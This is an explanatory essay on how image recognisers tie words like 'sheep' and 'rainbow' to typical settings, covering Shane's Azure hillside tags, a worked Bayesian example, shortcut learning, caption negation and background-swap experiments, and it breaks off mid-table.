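# Do image models learn what "sheep" and "rainbow" refer to, or the scenes in which they usually appear?

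## Sheep tags on empty fields, and what the question asks

Image recognition software assigns words to pictures. Photo libraries use it for search, and describing programs use it to tell blind people what an image shows. A recogniser is any trained system that takes an image and returns a label, a tag or a yes/no answer about an object. Nearly all recognisers today are neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. They learn from pictures that people have labelled or captioned, without being given a definition of a sheep. Those pictures show sheep together with their usual setting, which is mostly grass. An object's setting is everything else in the image, including the background and any accompanying things. There is a good deal of research, and some philosophy, on how far the word "sheep" in such a system is tied to the animal and how far to the whole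 scene.

### The 2018 observations

In March 2018 Janelle Shane, an optics research scientist who trains neural networks for comic effect, published *Do neural nets dream of electric sheep?* (2018) on her blog AI Weirdness. The magazine Nautilus reprinted it within days as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018). Shane had sent landscape photographs to the image-tagging service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The service tagged one photograph of a green hillside "sheep", but Shane enlarged the picture, checked all of it and found no animals. It tagged a second picture both "sheep" and "rainbow". Shane knew that sheep had been nearby, though none were in the frame, and the "rainbow" tag apparently came from the wet, rainy scene. She reports that the service returned "sheep" for every landscape of that type.

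The network made the opposite error with real sheep in odd places. It labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep or goats in somebody's arms as dogs, and sheep with orange paint on them as flowers. Sheep on leashes were labelled as dogs, those in cars as dogs or cats, and those in water sometimes as birds or even polar bears. Goats in trees were labelled as birds, or possibly giraffes. Shane's explanation was that the network had learned its own rule for "sheep" from labelled examples, and that this rule covered "a sort of treeless grassiness" as well as the animal.

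Retellings of the story tend to omit that Shane used more than one program. She gathered many more pictures of misplaced sheep in a Twitter thread, and for that thread she mostly used NeuralTalk2, an open-source captioner that writes a sentence about an image. NeuralTalk2 replaced the code that came with Karpathy and Li's *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (2015). Shane does not say which program made which error, so the two kinds of error may well come from different systems, with Azure tagging sheep on empty hills and NeuralTalk2 describing many real sheep as cats and dogs.

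In one case, the service that missed the sheep was certainly Azure. In Lexica's MetaFilter thread *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?* (2018), a user described giving Azure a painting of Jesus holding a lamb. Azure captioned it "a man talking on a cell phone", with a confidence of 0.47. Its sixteen tags included cellphone, mountain and food, but not sheep, lamb or animal. The lamb's unusual place could have caused the error, but so could other things, including the fact that the image was a painting.

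Examples like these show that the error exists and that the wrong word often suits the setting. An animal in somebody's arms, for instance, is usually a dog. We can't tell from them how often the error occurs, because Shane went looking for strange pictures and nobody counted the sheep photographs that were labelled correctly. Some of the errors may also have nothing to do with settings. The setting doesn't explain why goats in trees would be labelled as giraffes, since giraffes aren't usually found in trees either. Shane mentions a rumour that the training data held too many giraffes, and in an interview, Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, she describes "giraffe" as an answer that a recogniser tends to give when it has no better one.

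The cause can't be determined because Azure was a closed system, and outsiders could only send it pictures and look at the answers. The closest available description is *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild* (2016), in which Microsoft researchers Tran, He and colleagues describe a captioning system they had put online for the public. It is unclear whether Shane's pictures went through that system or a descendant of it, but its test results give some idea of how such systems handled unfamiliar pictures. Human judges rated 73% of the captions from its basic version good or excellent on pictures from MS COCO, which had also supplied training pictures, and only 32% on pictures from Instagram. Instagram pictures are also full of filters and abstract designs, though, so we can't tell how much of that drop was due to unfamiliar settings.

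Microsoft has since replaced the tagger. *Announcing general availability of Azure AI Vision Image Analysis 4.0 API* (Lu, 2023) presented a version built on Florence, a model Microsoft trained with billions of text-image pairs. Microsoft supported versions 1.0 to 3.1 of the older service only until 13 September 2026, according to Braintree's *Computer Vision retires in September* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Shane's test on a current system, although it would be inexpensive to run. Her blog, AI Weirdness, has three posts tagged "sheep", and only the one from 2018 is about recognition.

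### The tank story

Shane's post has limits, but it is much better evidence than the story people usually tell to make the same point. In that story, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and the network makes no mistakes. Then someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognize the weather rather than tanks.

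*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story through several decades of books, lectures and forum posts. The versions differ on nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the network picks up on clouds, shadows, the time of day or an accident in developing the film. No version can be traced to a report of the experiment. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, whose email about it appears in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. Fredkin recalled attending a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He remembered standing up to suggest that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anybody checked. The talk may have been about the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs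 and mentioned no such failure. A 1962 report in the same line of work even describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the picture.

The essay considers misleading regularities in training data a real but exaggerated danger. It accepts some documented cases, such as an older kind of classifier that identified horses by the copyright watermark on their photographs. It also points out that a much-cited network that told wolves from dogs by the snow had been trained badly on purpose. It argues that training on large, varied collections reduces reliance on simple rules, since a rule that works for one category rarely works for another. It cites a comparison in which a "car" classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when researchers moved it to another collection of photographs, which is a large drop but not a total failure.

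Azure's sheep tags on empty fields are awkward for this view, because they come from a named company's commercial product that any reader could try at home in 2018. But they don't refute it, since a tagger that is right nearly all the time can still produce a few bad tags.

### From pixels to a word

A neural network receives a digital image as a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. It multiplies these by adjustable numbers of its own and adds the results, in many successive layers, and the last layer produces a score for each word on a list. In training, a program feeds the network a labelled picture, compares the scores with the label, and shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have brought the scores closer to the label. It repeats this with other pictures, often millions of times. In the simplest form of this training, the label applies to the whole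 picture and doesn't mark which pixels are sheep and which are grass, so the network can learn to associate the word "sheep" with grass.

Just before the last layer, the network has reduced the picture to a list of perhaps one or two thousand numbers, called the picture's embedding. Pictures that the network treats alike have similar embeddings, so one can think of embeddings as points in a space, with those pictures close together.

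The final step from embedding to word is usually simple. The tagger computes a raw score for "sheep" as a weighted sum, *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the embedding, *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. It then converts *z* to a number between 0 and 1 using *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and prints the word if *p* is over some threshold, say 0.5.

Suppose a tagger uses an embedding of only two numbers. The first is 1 if the picture contains a woolly animal and 0 if it doesn't, and the second records a green field in the same way. Suppose also that training ends with a weight of 1 for wool, 3 for the field and a constant of −2. A sheep in a field gets *z* = 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, so *p* is 0.88 and the tagger adds the "sheep" tag. An empty field gets *z* = 3 − 2 = 1, so *p* is 0.73 and the tagger adds the tag there too.

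Real taggers have far more numbers but the same kind of last step. Tran and colleagues trained one classifier for 700 visual concepts and another for 1,500 objects, and both scored each word independently. Such a tagger can return no animal for a hillside, so when it tags empty grass "sheep", it was not forced to choose the least bad of several wrong answers. Other classifiers have to pick exactly one label from their list. If a sheep in a kitchen doesn't score highest as "sheep", they have to label it something else, and "cat" is a fair guess.

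Unlike a classifier, a contrastive image-text model has no fixed list of words. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP. One network turns images into embeddings, and another turns text into embeddings of the same length. Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To recognise what a picture shows, one writes candidate captions such as "a photo of a sheep" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Before CLIP, Tran and colleagues had already mapped pictures and captions into a common space, as lists of 1,000 numbers each, and ranked candidate captions by how well they matched the picture. Microsoft's migration guide now recommends SigLIP, Google's CLIP-style model, to some customers who have to leave the old tagging service.

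The same guide offers other customers OpenAI's GPT models. Those that accept images are image-language models, which take pictures as well as text and answer in text. Typically, a vision network turns the picture into a series of embeddings, and the language model uses these and the user's question to produce an answer word by word. The answer therefore depends on the picture, the wording of the question, and what the model has learned from text about which things go together. *When Vision AI Hallucinates Details* (2026), from the German research centre MCML, illustrates the risk with a photograph of a dog on a sofa. When asked whether a cat is sitting next to the dog, an assistant says yes, although there is no cat in the picture.

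### Four kinds of picture

An object and its usual setting can each be present or absent, which gives four possible cases. The table lists the invented tagger's figure for each case next to what Shane reported.

| Picture | Right answer | Invented tagger's *p* for "sheep" | Examples in AI Weirdness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep in a green field | sheep | 0.88 | found easily |
| Sheep indoors | sheep | 0.27 | "cat" |
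| Green field, no sheep | no sheep | 0.73 | "sheep" (Azure) |
| Indoors, no sheep | no sheep | 0.12 | none given |

The invented tagger is right about the sheep in the field and the empty room, and wrong about the sheep indoors and the empty field. Its score depends on the mix of test pictures. It would score 96% on a set of 100 with 48 pictures of sheep in fields, 48 of rooms without sheep, two of sheep indoors and two of empty fields. The photographs people take are probably lopsided in this way, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a recogniser has learned to distinguish the animal from the grass. Testing for that requires finding the rare combinations or making them by editing pictures.

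### Three questions in one

The question "Does the model have a concept of a sheep?" combines at least three questions, and answering one doesn't necessarily settle the others.

The easiest question to test is whether the output depends on the object, which concerns only the model's behaviour. One can remove the sheep from the picture and leave the field, or move the sheep elsewhere without altering the animal, and compare the answers. The dependence is a matter of degree. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), removing the natural background lowered recognisers' accuracy by some 12 to 16 percentage points, but they still gave the object's name as their top answer for 13.3% of pictures from which the object had been removed. A setting can also reduce accuracy. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compared whole scenes with single objects on a masked background.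 The image-language model LLaVA named more objects correctly without the scene (71% against 62%), while InternVL, another such model, named fewer (76% against 91%).

Whether anything inside the network tracks the object is a separate question. An internal variable tracks sheep if it is high for both kinds of picture with a sheep, wherever the sheep is, and low for both kinds without one. The invented tagger's wool number does this in all four rows of the table. The tagger still misses the sheep indoors because its last step gives the field three times the weight of the animal. So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the network lacks a separate representation of the object, and a right answer for a sheep on a hillside doesn't prove that it has one. The difference also matters for repair. Changing two weights would fix this tagger because it has a wool number, but no change to the last step would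 help if training had produced only a single number for "sheep with grass".

Some variables respond when no sheep is in the picture, and some of these responses are not mistakes. Somebody asked "is there a sheep in this field?" has to think of sheep in order to look for one. An image-language model given the same question presumably needs some internal state to do with sheep, whatever the picture shows, or it could not answer about sheep in particular. A photograph of a road sign with the word SHEEP on it is a similar case. Microsoft's overview of its image service lists reading text and tagging as separate features, so the service can return the written word as text without tagging an animal. A single network that handles both pictures and words might use the same variable for both, and then an observer could not tell from the variable's activity alone whether the network had registered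 an animal, a written word or a question.

Expectation can also be a good reason to think sheep are nearby. There were sheep near the second of Shane's hillsides, and a person who knew that kind of country might reasonably have guessed so from the photograph. Azure's error was to present such a guess as a tag, which a customer will take as a statement about what is in the picture. Whether the tag did state that, or whether "sheep" meant something closer to "sheep country" for this system, depends on what fixes the meaning of a word that a machine has learned from examples.

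## Why training on labelled pictures ties a word to its setting

A recogniser that makes the best possible guesses about pictures like its training pictures will use the setting whenever the setting helps predict the label. This follows from probability theory, so it holds for any learning method, not just neural networks. A recogniser can therefore tag an empty hillside "sheep" even if nothing went wrong in training.

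### The odds of "sheep"

Suppose a recogniser registers two things about a picture: its setting, and whether a woolly shape is discernible in it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the odds that the right label is "sheep":

P(sheep | setting, shape) / P(other | setting, shape) = P(sheep) / P(other) × P(setting, shape | sheep) / P(setting, shape | other)

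Here P(A | B) is the probability of A given B, and "other" means any picture without a sheep. Now assume that setting and shape are independent given the label. In other words, the woolly shape is equally easy to make out in every kind of sheep picture, and false woolly shapes are equally common in every kind of other picture. The last fraction then splits in two:

odds of "sheep" = P(sheep) / P(other) × P(setting | sheep) / P(setting | other) × P(shape | sheep) / P(shape | other)

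The first factor is the prior odds, or how common sheep pictures are overall. The other two are likelihood ratios, each dividing how often a piece of evidence appears in sheep pictures by how often it appears in other pictures.

In an example with invented numbers, there is one sheep picture for every 20 others. Fields appear in 80% of sheep pictures and 2% of others, so the ratio of the two rates is 40. A woolly shape can be made out in 30% of sheep pictures and 1% of others, a ratio of 30. No such shape can be made out in the other 70% and 99%, a ratio of 0.71. Kitchens appear in 0.1% of sheep pictures and 5% of others, a ratio of 0.02.

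| Picture | Prior odds | Ratio for setting | Ratio for shape | Odds of "sheep" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep in a field | 1/20 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 98% |
| Empty field | 1/20 | 40 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 59% |
| Sheep in a kitchen | 1/20 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Empty kitchen | 1/20 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.0007 | 0.07% |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the rule the same form as the last step of a real tagger, *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*. The weights and the constant come from the logarithms of the ratios and the prior odds. An ordinary last layer can therefore compute the rule exactly if the embedding records the setting and the shape.

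The recogniser tags an empty field "sheep" because the sheep in its training photographs are so often too small to see. In a set of 21,000 training pictures, 1,000 of them with sheep, the numbers above give 956 that show a field with no discernible woolly shape. Of those, 560 are labelled "sheep", presumably because the person who wrote the label had been there or had looked more closely at the white specks. The recogniser can't distinguish these 560 from the other 396. If it tags all 956, it is right more often than not, but it also tags the fields that really are empty. If the shape were discernible in 95% of sheep pictures instead of 30%, the share of these seemingly empty fields labelled "sheep" would drop from 59% to about 9%.

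The model misses the sheep in the kitchen for a different reason. In the same 21,000 pictures, we would expect ten kitchens with some other woolly thing, such as a dog or a rug, and only 0.3 with a discernible sheep, so "not a sheep" is the better guess for something woolly in a kitchen.

If the recogniser has to answer yes or no, it makes the fewest mistakes on these numbers by tagging every picture of a field and no others. This rule makes 600 mistakes in 21,000 pictures, compared with 900 for tagging every discernible woolly shape. It would also score 97% on new photographs from the same source, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem. But it would wrongly tag every picture in a batch of empty hillsides like Shane's and miss every lamb in a batch taken in farmhouse kitchens.

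The independence assumption isn't quite true, because a sheep in a kitchen is close to the camera and much easier to make out than one on a distant hill. A deep network can represent such an exception, but it would have to learn it from pictures of sheep in kitchens, and there are hardly any.

### Rules that fit the same pictures

In the example so far, the grass is useful because the animals are hard to see. If every sheep is clearly visible, the recogniser can identify them without the grass, but it may still use the grass because doing so causes few errors on the training pictures.

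The lopsided set of 100 pictures described earlier had only two sheep indoors and two empty fields. The rule "tag the animal" gets all 100 right, "tag the field" gets 96, and "tag anything with an animal or a field" gets 98. A few careless labels could wipe out differences this small, and without the four unusual pictures, all three rules would score the same. Holding some pictures back for testing doesn't help, since they come from the same collection and have the same gaps.

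D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do about equally well on new data from the training source. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, where the best predictor for the training data has to use a cue that will later fail. Their example of a conflict is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the skin in the picture might not. The distant flocks are also a conflict, because the field carries information that the few pixels of animal don't. Clearly visible sheep that are always on grass are a case of underspecification.

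To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image recogniser, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets things like a network's starting numbers. They performed almost identically on ordinary ImageNet test pictures, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They varied more on heavily pixelated versions, where the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. The copies therefore differed in some way that the ordinary test didn't measure.

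The researchers also used ObjectNet, a set of crowdsourced photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions, which is closer to the sheep problem. Here the evidence for underspecification is weaker. The copies averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so they all did about equally badly, and a defect that appears with every seed looks more like a structural conflict or a preference built into the method. Pairs of copies did disagree on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same categories. Some of this disagreement is expected, though, because networks that are mostly wrong can give many different wrong answers.

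*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on data from the training source but fails on data that differ systematically from it. Its clearest example uses drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple three-layer network learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the shapes had moved.

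Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location, even though people find it obvious that shape was the point. The network relied on location because of its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. They conclude more generally that data alone rarely determine what a network learns, and that a bigger collection doesn't necessarily help if it repeats the same regularities. That seems right for sheep, since a million more photographs of sheep on grass would add very little, while a thousand of sheep on tarmac might add a lot.

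### The pull of simple cues

When several rules fit the labelled pictures, training tends to find a simple one, and a rule for recognising grass is simpler than a rule for recognising sheep. Grass usually fills much of the picture, and almost any patch is enough to identify it, while a sheep may be large or small, standing or lying down, and half hidden by a wall.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong this tendency can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a vehicle, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Either half was enough to classify the picture, but the trained networks used only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the pictures, the networks did no better than guessing, and when they shuffled the vehicles instead, the scores barely changed. On some artificial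 data, networks used the simplest feature even though more complicated ones predicted the label better. The researchers conjectured that networks rely on backgrounds in real photographs as they relied on the digit here.

Later work suggests that this is too strong as a general account. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) examined cases in which the simple feature predicts the label only for certain subgroups of the data, and found that the complex features kept some of their predictive power. Real photographs are closer to these cases than to the glued pictures, because grass also appears with cows, horses and golfers, and a network that has to label all of these can't rely on grass alone.

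A second correction concerns the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A description has two parts: the rule, and the extra information needed to put right the rule's errors. If the rule takes *L* bits to state and wastes an average of *D* bits on each picture compared with the ideal rule, the total for *N* pictures is

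*L* + *N* × *D*

With few pictures the cost of stating the rule dominates, so a cheap rule wins even if it is rather inaccurate. With more pictures the errors add up. A field rule and an animal rule come out equal at

*N* = (*L*<sub>animal</sub> − *L*<sub>field</sub>) / (*D*<sub>field</sub> − *D*<sub>animal</sub>)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the field rule takes 1,000 bits to state and the animal rule takes 50,000, but the animal rule uses a tenth of a bit less per picture. After 490,000 pictures, the animal rule needs fewer bits in total. If more of the pictures show sheep off the grass, the field rule needs more bits per picture, so the animal rule overtakes it after fewer pictures.

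The same formula predicts a second switch, with more data, if the background still carries information that the animal doesn't. The shortest description then comes from a rule that combines animal and background, and that rule can do worse in new settings than the animal-only rule it replaces. A recogniser may therefore depend least on the setting when its training set is neither very small nor very large. Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on handwritten digits with added colours and small watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points agreed closely across their experiments, with a correlation of 0.976, but this was a toy problem in which each cue was separate and adjustable. The networks also shifted gradually from one cue to another, whereas the theory predicts sudden jumps. Nobody can yet use the formula to tell whether a model trained on billions of web pictures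 is past the second switch.

### What captions leave out

People hardly ever caption a picture of an empty field "no sheep", though many such examples would help a model separate sheep from grass. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain this by the ordinary rules of conversation. Nobody captions a picture of a dog and a cat "there are no parrots", because readers would wonder why parrots were mentioned.

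The researchers searched several collections for negation words and checked samples by hand to see whether the words described anything visible. They estimate that 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images from the web, contain a negation that does. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found negation words in 0.70% of the captions in a smaller LAION collection, but many of these had nothing to do with what the picture showed, as in a recipe for ribs that promised the cook would not fail.

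Contrastive image-text models learn from collections like these, and they handle negation badly. Park and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of faces and pairs of captions such as "wearing glasses" and "not wearing glasses". Averaged over 40 features, CLIP picked the right caption 60.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader set of tests, and many of those results were also near chance. The way these models compare pictures with text adds to the difficulty. *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) points out that a similarity score can go up simply because the picture and caption share a concept. "A field with no sheep" mentions sheep, so it may match a picture full of them.

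Kamath and colleagues argue that collecting more captions of the same kind won't fix this, because people will keep following the same conversational habits. Asking for the missing information does help. Park and colleagues had language models write captions saying that plausible objects were absent, then trained CLIP's text network further on these and other negated captions. One version of CLIP improved from 71% to 80% on a test of choosing between "there is" and "there is no" captions.

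Trouble with the word "no" is separate from trouble with empty fields. A model could misread "no sheep" and still give the plain caption "a sheep" a low score on an empty hillside. What matters for the sheep problem is that an object missing from the caption may still be in the picture. A photograph captioned "Yorkshire in May" may contain no sheep, or forty that the photographer didn't think worth mentioning. A training program that treats every unmentioned object as absent will make mistakes, mostly about small objects in the background.

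### Grass and rain

Shane's second hillside picture had two wrong tags, "sheep" and "rainbow". Grass is common in sheep pictures and wet weather is common in rainbow pictures, so both tags get large likelihood ratios. But the two correlations exist for quite different reasons.

Grass accompanies sheep because they eat it and farmers keep them on it, but a sheep on a lorry is still a sheep. Geirhos and colleagues rightly call the link between grazing cows and grassland a natural relationship, but it depends on farming and on where people take photographs, so it could change without any change in the animals.

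Rain and sun, by contrast, are physical conditions of a rainbow. Drops of water bend sunlight and reflect it back towards the viewer, so the drops must be in front of the viewer and a fairly low sun behind. Spray from a waterfall can replace the rain, but a rainbow can't be photographed without drops and sunlight.

Completely dry air always rules out a natural rainbow, but the absence of grass never rules out a sheep. Neither wet air nor grass is enough to show that the object is present. Most wet landscapes have no rainbow, because the sun is behind cloud, too high or in the wrong part of the sky. If Azure did tag the hillside because it looked wet, it treated a necessary condition for a rainbow as a sufficient one. Photographers probably encourage this mistake, since a rainbow is one of the few reasons to take a camera out in the rain, and this would make rainbows far more common in photographs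 of wet hills than on the hills themselves.

Labelled photographs show which things occur together, but not which features are part of a thing, which are conditions for it and which are just nearby. A recogniser trained on them represents the link between sheep and grass with the same kind of number as the link between rainbows and rain. Distinguishing these relationships requires other information, such as pictures from places where the usual pattern doesn't hold, or an explanation of how rainbows form.

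### When using the setting is reasonable

Using the setting can still be sensible, and people do it too. A blurred slab in front of a monitor is probably a keyboard, and a tawny shape on a city street is very unlikely to be a lion. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) reviews a large literature on recognisers built to use the setting, especially for small or unclear objects.

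Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against calling every link between an object and its background "spurious". They compared recognition from whole pictures with recognition from a crop around the object. For Google's SigLIP 2, cropping lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 82.1% to 77.2%, partly because the automatic cropping sometimes picked out the wrong object. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that recognisers tend to get wrong, cropping raised accuracy from 60.9% to 64.6%. They then built a system that looks at both the crop and the whole picture and chooses the more confident answer, after allowing for how much the crop looks like a complete object. It scored 82.4% on ImageNet and 65.9% on ImageNet-A. So a recogniser can depend less on the setting and still use it.

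The defence has two limits. First, the likelihood ratios have to suit the place where people use the recogniser. A ratio of 40 for fields may be right for holiday photographs from Wales but badly wrong for a country that grows wheat. Second, people who read the tag usually know something about the setting already. If they know that a photograph shows a Welsh hillside, they learn nothing new from a "sheep" tag that comes from the grass, and if they treat it as fresh evidence, they count the grass twice.

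Missing the sheep in the kitchen is also harder to excuse than the mistake about the empty field. The invented recogniser gave the sheep 3% because a woolly shape was fairly weak evidence, appearing in one in 100 pictures without sheep. A clear view of a sheep's face and legs should be far better evidence. Suppose such a view were as common in sheep pictures as the woolly shape, but appeared in only one in 100,000 pictures without sheep. The likelihood ratio would be 30,000, and the sheep in the kitchen would get 97%, even though the kitchen still lowers the odds by a factor of 50. A recogniser can therefore make sensible use of the setting without missing a sheep in plain view.

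## Experiments that remove the object or change the background

Photographs of sheep in kitchens are rare, but they can be made with editing software. Since about 2016, researchers have cut objects out of photographs, filled in the holes, pasted the objects into other scenes, and checked whether recognisers still give the right label. This lets them test the same object in many settings. However, edited pictures also differ from photographs in other ways, so the editing may cause some of the errors.

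### Blacked-out objects

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out the objects in ImageNet photographs and trained AlexNet, an early deep network for image recognition, to name the missing object from a list of 1,000 labels. It got 14.4% of the test pictures right, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, which shows that backgrounds carry a lot of information about the objects in front of them.

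This network had nothing else to learn from, so its result doesn't show how much of that information an ordinary recogniser uses. A copy of AlexNet trained on normal photographs named the missing object in only 3.8% of the blacked-out pictures. It scored 58.2% on whole photographs and 50.7% on crops of the object, so removing most of the setting lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points, while removing the object lowered it by 54.4. However, photographs rarely contain black rectangles, so these may have confused the ordinary network and hidden some of its reliance on backgrounds.

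### Animals in new places

Photographs from a new place change the background without any editing. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with photographs of cows tagged by Clarifai, a commercial tagger. Clarifai gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in an Alpine pasture. For one picture of cows by the sea, its top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another they included "mammal" but not "cow".

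The main experiment in "Recognition in Terra Incognita" used 57,868 pictures from camera traps at 20 places in the American Southwest. Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. A network was trained on pictures from ten of the places, then tested on new pictures from those places and on pictures from nine others. It named the wrong animal in 19.1% of pictures from the familiar places and 41.0% from the new ones. The places had mostly the same kinds of animal, but each had its own mix, so a network could do well at the familiar ones partly by learning to associate a certain bush with coyotes.

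The background can't easily explain all of this. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on crops of the animals, the error rates were much lower, but they still more than doubled from familiar places (8.1%) to new ones (19.6%). The crops contained a little background, and lighting and angle also differed between cameras. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these pictures to test wildlife recognisers, but the pictures can't separate the effect of the setting from everything else that changes with the camera.

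### Swapped backgrounds

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds gives more control, provided the effect of the pasting itself can be measured. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and cut out the objects. They pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of the same class, and also onto a background from a random class. Both composites have rough edges and mismatched lighting, so a difference in a model's accuracy between them should mostly come from what the background shows.

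A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on objects with same-class backgrounds, and 76.3% on objects with random ones. The drop attributable to the wrong background is therefore about 6 points rather than the full 20, because moving objects onto same-class backgrounds already lowered accuracy by 14. The 6-point figure may be slightly too low, since even a same-class background can suit an object poorly, as when a bee is placed on a beetle's leaf. Across five ImageNet networks, the gap between same-class and random backgrounds was 6 to 14 points. It was 13 to 22 for networks trained only on pictures from the nine classes.

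Xiao and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the second group did worse. Training with finer labels narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points. Using 16 times as many pictures raised accuracy but hardly affected the gap. Training on objects with random backgrounds nearly closed the gap, so these networks can learn to ignore the background, though this training also lowered their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

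The most quoted result is that for 87.5% of the objects, some background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because the researchers searched for the most misleading background for each object. It is a poor guide to how often an ordinary change of scene would cause an error.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to do better on pictures with no object in them, and to have a smaller gap in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds. They used the background more effectively when there was no object and were misled by it less when there was one, which is roughly how a good recogniser should treat a weak clue.

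### Backgrounds at measured distances

*How Far Is Too Far?* introduces a larger collection, ImageNet-OOC1k, in which the mismatch between object and background varies by degrees. The researchers started from ImageNet photographs with accurate outlines of the objects. A person made each background-only image by marking the area to remove and running an inpainting program, which fills the area with invented pixels, and repeated this if necessary. They kept 1,137 backgrounds that passed inspection, along with 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 categories. For the main test, they pasted objects at random positions into 260 of the backgrounds, usually sizing them to about half the picture's width or height. This gave 953,862 composites, which they ran through 35 recognisers.

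They took their measure of mismatch from the last layer of trained classifiers. That layer holds a list of weights for each label, the *w* in *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*. If two labels have similar weights, a picture that scores highly for one tends to score highly for the other. The distance between labels *i* and *j* is

*D*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − (*w*<sub>*i*</sub>·*w*<sub>*j*</sub>) / (|*w*<sub>*i*</sub>| |*w*<sub>*j*</sub>|)

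The distance between two labels is 0 if their lists of weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers computed it for ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the labels by their distance from the label of the object removed from it. The ranking therefore depends on how similar the new object's label is to the old one's, not on how well the new object fits the scenery. A pasture from a photograph of an ox counts as a close match for a ram if "ox" and "ram" have similar weights.

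Accuracy fell as the distance grew for all 35 recognisers. The drop from the closest backgrounds to the most distant ranged from 9 to 19 points and averaged 14.5. Each step of 100 ranks multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 0.963, so moving from the closest end of the scale to the most distant reduced the odds by about 30%. This effect is moderate. ViT-B/16, the vision transformer that the researchers studied most closely, was still right about 57% of the time over a sample spread evenly across the scale.

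On the background-only images, six models named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average. For some of the 35, the right label was among the top five answers about 40% of the time. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 labels closest to the missing object, compared with 2.9% by chance. This looks a lot like Azure's tagging of the hillsides, but these classifiers have to pick one of their 1,000 labels, so 13.3% isn't an estimate of how often a tagger would report sheep that aren't there.

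Accuracy declined with distance overall, but when the researchers looked at each of the 260 backgrounds separately, it fell for 184 and rose for 76. Most of the backgrounds with a steep fall were natural scenes, while indoor and built-up scenes more often showed a rise. The researchers suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but they haven't tested this. It's also possible that, on a closely related background, a model might give the pasted object the label of the similar one it replaced, a mistake it wouldn't make with a very different object.

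### Evidence that the final answer loses

A wrong answer could mean that the network didn't detect the object, or that it did but the background had more influence on the label. The design of a vision transformer makes it possible to investigate which happened. ViT-B/16 divides a picture into 196 square patches and gives each one an embedding. Each of its 12 layers then updates these embeddings with information from other patches. An extra embedding gathers information from all the patches, and the last step computes the label from this embedding alone.

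The researchers applied the same last step to each patch's embedding to see what label it would get if it were the summary. They did this for 75,000 composites and called an error "found but lost" if at least 20 patches had the right label, and "no detection" if fewer did.

| Final answer | Share of composites | Patches with the object's label | Right label in the top five |
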